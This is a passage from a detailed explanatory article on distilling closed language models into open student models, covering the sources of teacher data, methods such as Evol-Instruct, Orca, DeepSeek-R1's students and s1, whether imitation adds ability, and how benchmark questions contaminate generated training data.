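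The version of the teacher is usually uncertain too. Each record on the dataset card has an identifier and a list of messages labelled only "human" or "gpt". The card's uploader states that the answers come from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 16 days before LMSYS announced Vicuna, so GPT-3.5 probably wrote most of Vicuna's first dataset. Some copies of the data must have held more information, because Zheng and colleagues picked out conversations with at least three turns by GPT-4. They grouped these by similarity and took one from each group to make a set of 3,000.

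Nobody recorded whether users had pasted in exam or benchmark questions, which is a more serious gap for evaluation. Students had an obvious reason to paste exam questions, and anyone curious about ChatGPT's abilities could have tried it on a published test. If a user did this and shared the conversation, the question and ChatGPT's answer went into the data used to train the student model, even if the question was not in ChatGPT's own training data.

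The cleaning steps would not have caught such a question, because it looks like any other request. Gudibande and colleagues guarded against leakage in their human evaluation by removing test prompts whose BLEU similarity to any training example was above 20 percent, but this did not protect benchmarks such as MMLU. In its announcement, LMSYS lists contamination as a weakness of existing benchmarks but describes no search for benchmark questions in Vicuna's data.

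Outsiders cannot run that search on the original data either. LMSYS states in the documentation for *FastChat*, its training code, that it will not release the ShareGPT dataset. Anonymous uploaders have published similar collections, but these may differ from the data LMSYS used.

### Three ways to improve generated data

Generated requests avoid some of these gaps because the developer knows which model answered and keeps every prompt. But Alpaca's requests were mostly simple and its answers short. Three projects in 2023 tried to improve on this kind of data.

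| | GPT-4 answers | WizardLM | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 |
| Source of requests | Alpaca | Alpaca, then rewritten | FLAN, a collection of academic tasks |
| Size | 52,000 examples | 250,000 examples, with 70,000 used in training | 5 million answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 million from GPT-4 |
| Central step | Replace the answers | Make the requests harder | Ask for explanations |
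| Student | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |

### GPT-4 answers to Alpaca's requests

In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) made the simplest change by sending Alpaca's 52,000 instructions to GPT-4 and storing one answer of up to 512 tokens for each. They also made a Chinese version by having ChatGPT translate the instructions and GPT-4 answer them in Chinese.

They then trained LLaMA 7B on the English data with Alpaca's training schedule. Alpaca used the same instructions and base model, so any difference between the two students should come mainly from the answers. Crowd workers compared them on the 252 practical instructions written for Self-Instruct, and found the GPT-4 student more helpful in 54 percent of votes and Alpaca more helpful in 20 percent. Most votes on honesty and harmlessness were ties, and Alpaca was slightly ahead in the rest.

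An automatic test ranked the models differently. Peng and colleagues compared answers to 9,000 questions from Unnatural Instructions with the dataset's reference answers. Alpaca had a higher average ROUGE-L score than both the GPT-4 student and GPT-4 itself. Peng and colleagues explain that when the reference was very short, GPT-4 and its student often gave the right answer but added words to make it sound conversational, which lowers the ROUGE-L score. The student had picked up this phrasing from GPT-4. The references may also have favoured Alpaca, because text-davinci-002 wrote them and Alpaca's teacher was its successor, text-davinci-003.

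### Evol-Instruct

Improving the answers in a training set does not make simple requests more demanding. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the difficulty of requests from 1 to 10 and found that even the ShareGPT conversations contained few hard ones. Their method, Evol-Instruct, has a model rewrite existing requests over several rounds.

In each round, the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each request. Five of them ask the model to make the request harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general ideas with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding complicated input such as code or a database table. The sixth asks for a new request in the same domain that is about as long and as difficult, but rarer. The harder version should be only "a bit harder" and add no more than 10 to 20 words, because Xu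 and colleagues expected a dataset full of extremely complex requests to make the student generalise worse.

This invented example shows how a request could change over four rounds:

| Rewriting prompt | Request |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | List three ways to save water at home. |
| Add a constraint | List three ways to save water at home that cost nothing and that a tenant can start without asking the landlord. |
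| Replace general ideas with specific ones | List three ways for two tenants in a small city flat with an old toilet and an electric shower to save water at no cost and without asking the landlord. |
| Require more reasoning | The same request, followed by: "Estimate how many litres each one saves in a week, show the calculation and rank them." |
| Create a rarer request | Plan how two people on a houseboat can make 200 litres of fresh water last ten days, with a daily allowance for each use and the calculation behind it. |

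For complicated input, the prompt also contains worked examples. One starts with "Shell scp file", a request about a command for copying files between computers. The rewritten version is a full question from someone who can reach a server only through port 80, including the command they tried and the error message they got.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did the rewriting and then answered each new request. The program rejected a rewrite in four cases:

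- ChatGPT judged it equivalent to the original request.
- The answer contained the word "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, which suggested that the teacher could not cope with the request.
- The answer consisted only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
- The rewrite had copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

When a request was rejected, its earlier version went back into the pool for the next round. Four rounds on 52,000 requests took 624,000 API calls. Including the originals, the four rounds could have produced at most 260,000 examples, and about 250,000 remained. Like Alpaca's filters, these rules do not check whether answers are correct. This matters more here because the teacher is more likely to make mistakes on harder requests.

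Xu and colleagues trained WizardLM from LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the examples, to match the size of Vicuna's dataset. For comparison, they replaced the original answers in Alpaca's training data with new ones from ChatGPT, so both students had the same teacher and differed mainly in the requests they were trained on. With GPT-4 as judge, WizardLM outperformed this version of Alpaca by 6.2 percent on a new test of 218 instructions.

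Human annotators also preferred WizardLM to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Its win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher on the new test, but only 3.8 points higher on the 80 questions LMSYS had written for Vicuna. Xu and colleagues had included more difficult instructions in the new test, the kind their method was meant to teach, so the smaller margin may be a better guide to ordinary requests. Other developers have since applied Evol-Instruct to programming and mathematics, and some of the resulting data overlaps with benchmarks.

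### Orca's explanations

In *Orca* (2023), Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft asked the teacher model to explain its answers to existing questions. The questions came from FLAN, the collection of academic tasks used to fine-tune FLAN-T5.

Before each question, the researchers placed one of 16 system messages, which are instructions about how a model should respond. One asked the teacher to think step by step and justify its steps, and another asked it to answer as if speaking to a five-year-old. Each training example for the student contained the system message, the question and the teacher's full response, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an explanation trace.

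Suppose a question asks how much 12 pens cost if three cost £2. A traditional dataset might contain only the answer, "£8". An explanation trace would add that 12 pens make four groups of three, and four groups at £2 each cost £8. The student then learns to predict these steps as well as the answer, instead of having to infer a method from the answer alone.

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5 million questions, and GPT-4 answered 1 million of them. The student trained first on GPT-3.5's answers, then on GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 was cheaper and faster to query, and Mukherjee and colleagues also expected its simpler explanations to prepare the student for GPT-4's longer ones. Microsoft did not publish the data, but volunteers built an open imitation called OpenOrca.

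### Hidden and summarised reasoning

In 2025 and 2026, developers have wanted the teacher's reasoning as well as explanations of its finished answers. Reasoning models write out this reasoning at length before they answer, trying approaches, checking results and correcting mistakes. It is valuable training data. In Jiang's experiment, students scored less than half as well on MATH-500 when they were trained on the teacher's answers without the reasoning.

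Closed providers often withhold their models' raw reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed ChatGPT users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In 2025, Google began to show summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic began to summarise long reasoning from its Claude 4 models.

A summary of the teacher's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full reasoning as training data. It may show that the teacher tried two methods and chose the second, but leave out the calculation that ruled out the first. A student trained on such summaries would learn to write them without practising the missing steps.

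Developers can still ask a closed model to explain its answer, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. The model then writes a new explanation, which may leave out failed attempts in the hidden reasoning and may differ from how the model reached the answer. Developers can instead use a teacher that returns its full reasoning, such as R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 under a licence that permits distillation.

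### Data that developers can still obtain

People still publish conversations with closed models, now mostly through the chatbots' own share links. *sharetrawl*, a dataset updated weekly, contained 244,484 such conversations in September 2026. About 114,000 came from ChatGPT, 80,000 from Grok, 19,000 from Gemini and 8,000 from Claude, with the rest from five other assistants. Nearly 105,000 of the conversations date from 2026. The maintainers find the links in web archives, public code and online forums, and open each one in a browser to copy the text.

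The *sharetrawl* records are more informative than ShareGPT's, but have some of the same gaps. The model is identified only where the chatbot's operator discloses it, and the field for the model's "thinking" can hold only the reasoning that the provider chose to show. The maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", so the sample is still skewed. Access is limited to approved, non-commercial research, and the chatbot operators' terms still apply, so a company could not properly use the data to build a competing product.

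Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty by running the chat service themselves. LMSYS collected LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of conversations released in September 2023, on its own site, so it knew which model had answered each request. The WildChat project offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations. *sharetrawl*'s maintainers report that the latest version of WildChat runs to July 2025. Neither approach reveals whether a user copied a request from a benchmark.

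For reasoning data, developers can use teacher models that output their reasoning, and they have less reason to hide the source. OpenThoughts-114k, an open collection of reasoning examples from early 2025, names DeepSeek's R1 as its teacher. A smaller project from 2026, *GLM-5.2 · Conversation-50000x*, names the teacher in its title. It contains 50,000 reasoning traces from GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and lists the setting used as "High reasoning". The traces total 120 million tokens, an average of 2,400 each, compared with about 85 per example in Alpaca's data.

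These examples do not show how common such disclosure is. Knowing which model was the teacher does not rule out inherited contamination, even when that model is open, because developers generally publish a model's weights but not its training text.

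## What a student learns from a teacher's answers

The claims that Alpaca and Vicuna came close to OpenAI's models were based mainly on judges' favorable ratings of their answers. A group at UC Berkeley then tested similar student models on benchmarks and concluded that they had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. In 2025, however, students trained on long reasoning traces made large gains in mathematics. Differences in training data and base models explain much of this contrast, but researchers still disagree about whether a teacher's answers add ability or bring out ability the base model already had.

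### The Berkeley experiments

In the Berkeley study *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (first released in May 2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained three base models to imitate ChatGPT: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat platform. To measure the effect of quantity, they trained students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this mix.

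About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated about 70 percent of the 13-billion-parameter student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 also judged the answers and showed the same trends, but favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the workers did. The ratings soon stopped improving with more training data but kept rising with larger base models.

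The researchers also ran MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Students trained on the ChatGPT mix did no better than their base models on any of these benchmarks, and did worse on some. More data brought little or no gain, but scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. They argued that a small amount of imitation data, perhaps a thousandth of what the model saw in pretraining, could not close the gap with ChatGPT. They advised open developers to build better base models.

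### Broad data and targeted data

Imitation did work when the training data matched the test. For Natural Questions, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of a seed set. For summarisation, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages and tested the student on news articles. This table compares the targeted data with the broad mix. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference.

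| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad mix | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad mix | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model started 11 points behind ChatGPT. Training on the 6,000 targeted examples narrowed the gap by seven points, while training on the much larger broad mix widened it by five.

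Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, so some of the five-point loss may come from chattier phrasing rather than forgotten facts.

The seven-point gain is also hard to interpret. Six thousand examples cover only a tiny share of the facts in Wikipedia, so the student probably did not learn most of the answers from them. It may have learned to reply briefly with facts it already had from pretraining. Some of the questions ChatGPT wrote may also have overlapped with the test.

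### Style without accuracy

The researchers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's to measure how much of its style the students had copied. They also sampled a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt and compared it with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely an imitator could match ChatGPT.

| Measure | LLaMA, untrained | Student, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
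|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap with ChatGPT's individual words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

On these measures, the student was nearly as close to ChatGPT as ChatGPT was to itself. Most of the change came early, and after 20 million tokens the student already wrote in an authoritative tone 99 percent of the time.

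One example shows how this could mislead a rater. The prompt was a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. REINFORCE lets a model act, adds up the reward, and makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The total reward varies widely between attempts, so learning is noisy. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates the expected reward. The actor, which chooses the actions, then learns from whether an action did better or worse than expected, which reduces the noise.

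ChatGPT's answer began with an overview, listed the changes and ended with a summary. It was mostly correct and explained that the critic reduces variance. The student's answer had the same three-part structure and confident tone, but its content was wrong. It claimed REINFORCE uses "a separate critic for each action", although REINFORCE has no critic. It also claimed REINFORCE learns the policy and the actor separately, but these are two names for the same thing. A rater who did not know the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

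Gudibande and colleagues warn that imitation can encourage this kind of error. If the base model has no information about how a critic works, writing a confident explanation still lowers the training loss, so the student learns to produce one whether or not it has the facts. They suggest that developers may even want to avoid teaching a model new knowledge during fine-tuning.

Copying the teacher's style also made the students much better at following instructions than their base models. They produced less toxic text because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. A developer with a strong base model could get these behaviours without paying people to write examples.

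### Limits of the 2023 result

The evidence for improving the base model is weaker than the advice suggests. The researchers used size to represent quality and acknowledged that better pretraining data or a better architecture could also improve a base model. Their smallest student was a GPT-2 model and the larger ones were LLaMA models, so the pretraining data changed along with the size. Only the comparison between the two LLaMA models isolates size, and the larger of those had just 13 billion parameters.

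The imitation data was also limited. Its three sources covered general conversations and question-answering, and none was a collection of worked solutions to hard problems, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a student could learn from such solutions. Gudibande and colleagues add that they tried only simple ways of collecting data, and that contamination might have inflated ChatGPT's benchmark scores, which would make the gap look larger than it was.

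### Students trained on R1's reasoning

DeepSeek released six students along with its reasoning model R1. R1 is an open model, but DeepSeek trained the students only on text, so the same method would work with a closed model that shows its reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes about 800,000 training examples, nearly half of them mathematics and about a quarter code. To make the 600,000 reasoning examples, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and reused some of the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the full set held about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest Berkeley dataset. DeepSeek trained the students on it two or three times, with no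 reinforcement learning afterwards.

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Each year's exam has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA.

| Base model of the student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
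| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| *For comparison: GPT-4o (not a student)* | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but was far behind it on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. The student built on Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better on AIME than the one built on a Llama model more than twice as large, so size mattered less than the Berkeley results might suggest.

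*DeepSeek-R1* does not report how the base models scored before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes this omission as a common flaw in distillation research. To separate gains in reasoning from gains in following instructions, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares R1's students with instruction-tuned versions of their base models.

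For the 32-billion-parameter student, the instruction-tuned version is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 26.7 on AIME 2024, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond. R1, the teacher, scored 79.8, 97.3 and 71.5. Distillation closed about 86 percent of the gap between the instruction-tuned model and R1 on AIME, and 58 percent on GPQA. These percentages are approximate because the two groups ran their tests differently.

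DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers for more than 10,000 training steps. This model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for the distilled student, so training on R1's solutions helped more than extensive reinforcement learning.

To limit contamination, DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words (a 10-gram) with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the pretraining data. The mathematics problems used for fine-tuning came only from competitions before 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that 10-gram matching misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. DeepSeek also could not filter the pretraining data of the students' base models, which came from Alibaba and Meta.

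### s1 and its thousand examples

s1 reached high scores with a tiny fraction of this data. Its teacher was a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, which at the time returned its reasoning through the API. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and stored Gemini's reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or its 7-billion-parameter sibling could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose examples across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. They also included 384 examples from sources they considered especially good, for a total of 1,000.

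They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The table compares the result with some variations and with DeepSeek's student of the same size.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
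| Trained on the full pool | 59,000 from Gemini | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| s1.1 | The same 1,000 questions, answered by R1 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

"Budget forcing" controls how long s1 reasons. If s1 tries to stop early, the program adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. If it runs too long, the program cuts it off and asks for an answer. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning, which Muennighoff and colleagues presented as reproducing the behaviour of OpenAI's o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of this effect comes from short length limits, which make the model perform worse than it otherwise would. On AIME 2024, forcing s1 to continue added only two correct answers out of 30. Training produced the larger gain, from eight correct answers to 15.

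A model judge rated only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions as correct. The researchers accepted incorrect traces because they wanted the student to learn how to reason, and a failed attempt can still show how to test an idea and abandon it.

The choice of examples mattered more. Training on 1,000 random examples from the quality-filtered pool gave a score of only 36.7 on AIME 2024, though such differences are uncertain because the test has 30 problems.

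For decontamination, Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that shared a run of eight words with the three benchmarks, a stricter rule than DeepSeek's ten-word one. But the pool contained nearly 12,000 problems from MATH, 348 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond subset, and AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. The 384 specially chosen examples came from these three sources, so more than a third of the training set resembled the tests in subject and format, though this is not contamination.

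AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because it took place after s1's release. Without budget forcing, s1 scored 26.7 on it, far below its 50.0 on the 2024 exam. s1.1, trained on R1's answers, fell only from 56.7 to 50.0. The drop for s1 does not prove contamination, because the new exam may have been harder and each problem is worth more than three points. The published comparison also has no AIME 2025 score for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so it does not show how much s1's training helped on new problems. The scores do suggest that the teacher matters, since s1 and s1.1 trained on the same questions and s1.1 solved almost twice as many of the 2025 problems.

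### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

Muennighoff and colleagues doubt that 1,000 examples could teach a model to reason. They suggest that Qwen had already seen large amounts of reasoning in pretraining, and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". The Berkeley group had made a similar argument about knowledge.

One way to test the idea is to give the base model many attempts at each question. If it never finds the right answer but the student does, the student has probably gained something. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, used this approach to separate two quantities. Accuracy is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all questions. Capability is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p_i is the chance of solving question i in one attempt and there are N questions, then:

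```
accuracy          = (1/N) · Σ_i p_i
capability at k   = (1/N) · Σ_i [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ]
```

A question that the model solves once in 100 attempts adds almost nothing to its accuracy, but the model has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy and capability can also rank two models differently. In an example from the paper, one model solves two questions 90 percent of the time and a third 0.3 percent of the time, while another solves all three half the time. The first has higher accuracy (0.60 against 0.50) but lower capability over 256 attempts (0.85 against 1.00).

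Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two students built on it. One was DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. They trained the other themselves, aiming to teach it a way of reasoning without any new mathematics, so they had the base model attempt each of 7,500 MATH training questions 256 times and dropped every question it never solved. QwQ-32B-Preview, another open reasoning model, then answered the remaining questions, and the student trained on up to four correct solutions to each.

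Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's gained capability. The researchers' own student rose from about 60 to 68 percent on MATH-500. It outperformed the base model when both had few attempts at each problem, but this lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. With 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, DeepSeek's student solved 70.0 percent and the base model solved 56.7 percent. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not improve its result.

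The difference is clearer on the hardest questions. The base model had solved each of 18 MATH-500 questions between one and four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's student never solved two of them, and the researchers' student never solved seven, although it had become more reliable on easier questions.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends a model's capability only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment shows that DeepSeek's student could solve problems its base model could not solve in hundreds of attempts, but not that new knowledge was the cause. DeepSeek's student had 800,000 examples and the other student at most 30,000, and the two also differed in teacher, subject matter and question difficulty. Any of these differences could have widened the range of problems the student could solve. The gain on AIME 2025 was four problems out of 30, and a model that makes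 256 attempts can sometimes reach the right whole-number answer through faulty reasoning.

Another of their experiments supports the opposite view, at least for accuracy. A version of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning was more accurate than the original, but given 256 attempts it solved no more of the MATH-500 questions (97.0 percent against 97.2). Training the original on this version's answers raised its accuracy on the test from 62.6 to 74.2 percent, while training it on its own correct answers raised it only to 63.4. A teacher can therefore improve a student's accuracy by almost 12 points even if the teacher can solve no more questions than the student could with enough attempts.

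Some gains come from a student switching to a mode it already has. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or answer directly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examined a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. With reasoning switched on, the best version of the method improved the smallest model by 7.4 points but three larger ones by only 0.8 to 2.2. With reasoning switched off, students of a reasoning teacher often began to reason anyway. Their responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 69.9 percent contained a stray marker from the reasoning mode. On a benchmark, this would look like an improvement in direct answering, although the model was using a skill it already had.

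### What reconciles the findings

In both the 2023 and 2025 results, students improved most on the kind of task in their training data. Three quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code, and its students made their largest gains in mathematics. The Berkeley students improved on Natural Questions after training on similar questions, and got worse after training on general conversation. In the Berkeley group's terms, distilling R1 is closer to local imitation on a very large scale than to copying everything R1 can do.

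Copying a teacher's style can also be more useful than the Berkeley results imply, depending on what the style consists of. The style of a 2023 ChatGPT answer was mostly headings, lists and a confident tone, which don't help a student with arithmetic. A reasoning trace shows the teacher trying an approach, checking it and starting again, and copying those habits can help a student solve problems. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models inherit such habits along with bad ones, such as continuing to deliberate after reaching the right answer. A student could therefore beat its base model at Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards exploration, but do worse than it on MATH-500.

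The amount of data does not explain the contrast. s1 nearly doubled its AIME 2024 score with 1,000 examples totaling 4.7 million tokens, about a thirtieth of the largest Berkeley dataset.

Some of this is due to the base models, as the Berkeley group would have predicted. Qwen2.5 was a much stronger starting point than the LLaMA of early 2023. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that R1's traces often failed to produce good results with Qwen2.5-3B, and that much larger teachers often did worse than QwQ-32B. Even a good teacher's traces have to suit the student. This makes the success of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student more surprising, though it may have succeeded because it started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

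Students still learn methods more easily than facts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), stronger distillation of a partly trained student improved its reasoning but worsened its recall of facts. That study used the teacher's probabilities, so the result may not apply to text distillation.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found that in text enrichment tasks, as in the actor-critic example, better writing came with less accurate content. A small Qwen3 model wrote much better summaries after learning from an eight-billion-parameter R1 reasoning model, gaining 18.7 points, while a non-reasoning teacher of the same size produced no clear gain. But on 22 short articles, the reasoning teacher's students scored 55 for faithfulness to the source, while the other teacher's students scored 74.

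The Berkeley group's broader claim, that more imitation data cannot close the gap to the teacher, does not fit later results in mathematics. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME 2024. These studies don't show how much of this result is due to the traces and how much to the newer base model, because none of them trained the original LLaMA models on R1's reasoning or Qwen2.5 on the Berkeley conversations. Those two experiments would separate the effects, provided that the test questions were newer than all the models involved.

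## How test questions get into the teacher and into the data it writes

When a test question reaches a student model through its teacher, the teacher was usually trained on the question and later wrote it, or something close to it, into the student's data. Sometimes a developer or user put the question in the teacher's prompt instead. There is good evidence that several closed models were trained on test questions. Generated datasets also contain close variants of test questions, but it is much harder to show that the teacher produced them from memory.

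### Copies on the public web

Benchmarks are small files that people copy freely. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each of HumanEval's 164 prompts. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, and the median was 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole benchmark into their own projects. Model developers collect training code from GitHub, so they have to remove dozens of copies of every problem to keep HumanEval out. Simple text matching misses the copies that have different variable names or wording.

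OpenAI looked for such copies in GPT-4's training data, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports an overlap with 25 percent of HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on the whole benchmark and 65.58 percent on the problems without a detected overlap. These figures imply a score of about 71 percent on the 41 or so overlapping problems, which is only two or three more correct answers than GPT-4 would have had there at the 65.58 percent rate.

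That comparison is reassuring about GPT-4's own score, but OpenAI searched for shared strings of 50 characters, so reworded copies may remain among the supposedly clean problems. The comparison also does not measure whether GPT-4 writes out HumanEval problems when someone asks it for new exercises, which is what matters for a student model.

### Benchmark material in developers' own data

Developers also add benchmark material themselves, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI deliberately included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, a legitimate use of that set. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had got into the training data by mistake, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. According to a footnote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI did not search the data from GPT-4's later training on human feedback for questions from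 TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

User requests are another source of training data. Wang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's newer models had been trained on the Super-NaturalInstructions test set through such requests, so they left those models out of the comparison on that test set in *Self-Instruct*. They included text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 when people rated answers to newly written instructions, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They based their suspicion on what they knew about OpenAI's data collection and did not test the models for memorised questions.

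### Benchmarks that researchers submit

Anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the company that runs it. If the company trains on what users send, the test can contaminate the next version of the model. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) calls this indirect data leaking and tries to measure how much had occurred with ChatGPT.

The researchers searched five literature databases and the proceedings of major conferences for work from late November 2022 to early October 2023. They found 255 papers, of which 212 evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. OpenAI stated at the time that it might train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on text sent through its API, so the researchers counted only papers that had used the website. There were 90, or about 42 percent of the 212. Most dated from before OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023,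 but some researchers were still using the website in September, often because it was free.

For each of the 90 papers, the team recorded which datasets the researchers had used and how many examples they had sent. The total was about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. For 142 datasets, researchers had sent more than 95 percent of the examples in the portion they used, and for 66, less than 5 percent.

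Only 5.6 percent of the 4.7 million examples, or roughly 264,000, came from portions labelled as test or development data. About 94 percent came from datasets for which the papers did not separate training from test portions, so the 4.7 million figure is not a count of test questions.

The total also depends on some assumptions. If a paper did not mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the researchers had submitted the full dataset, which could make the total too high. Unofficial tools automated the submission of full datasets through a website, and many of the papers mention using them. Balloccu and colleagues counted only the largest submission when several papers used the same dataset, which could make the total too low. They also could not count unpublished experiments.

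The survey shows what OpenAI received and was allowed to use, but not what it trained on. Users could opt out of training, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the researchers had. If OpenAI used these conversations, it would have had trouble filtering out the benchmarks, because researchers surround test questions with instructions and sometimes alter them. Some prompts even included the correct answers, either as worked examples or because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to grade other answers against them. The survey also cites an earlier finding that, after updates, ChatGPT improved on a benchmark that researchers had already shown it. This is consistent with OpenAI having trained on such conversations, but an update can raise a score for many other reasons.

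Matton and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen through an API if a provider has people annotate a sample of real requests for use in training. They also gave an unnamed commercial system parts of HumanEval prompts, leaving out enough that several programs would have been reasonable answers. The system returned the benchmark's exact reference solution. This is good evidence that it had been trained on HumanEval material, but it does not show whether the material came from a user's request or from one of the many copies on GitHub.

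### Evidence from closed models in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), which examined a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each report, the model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see.

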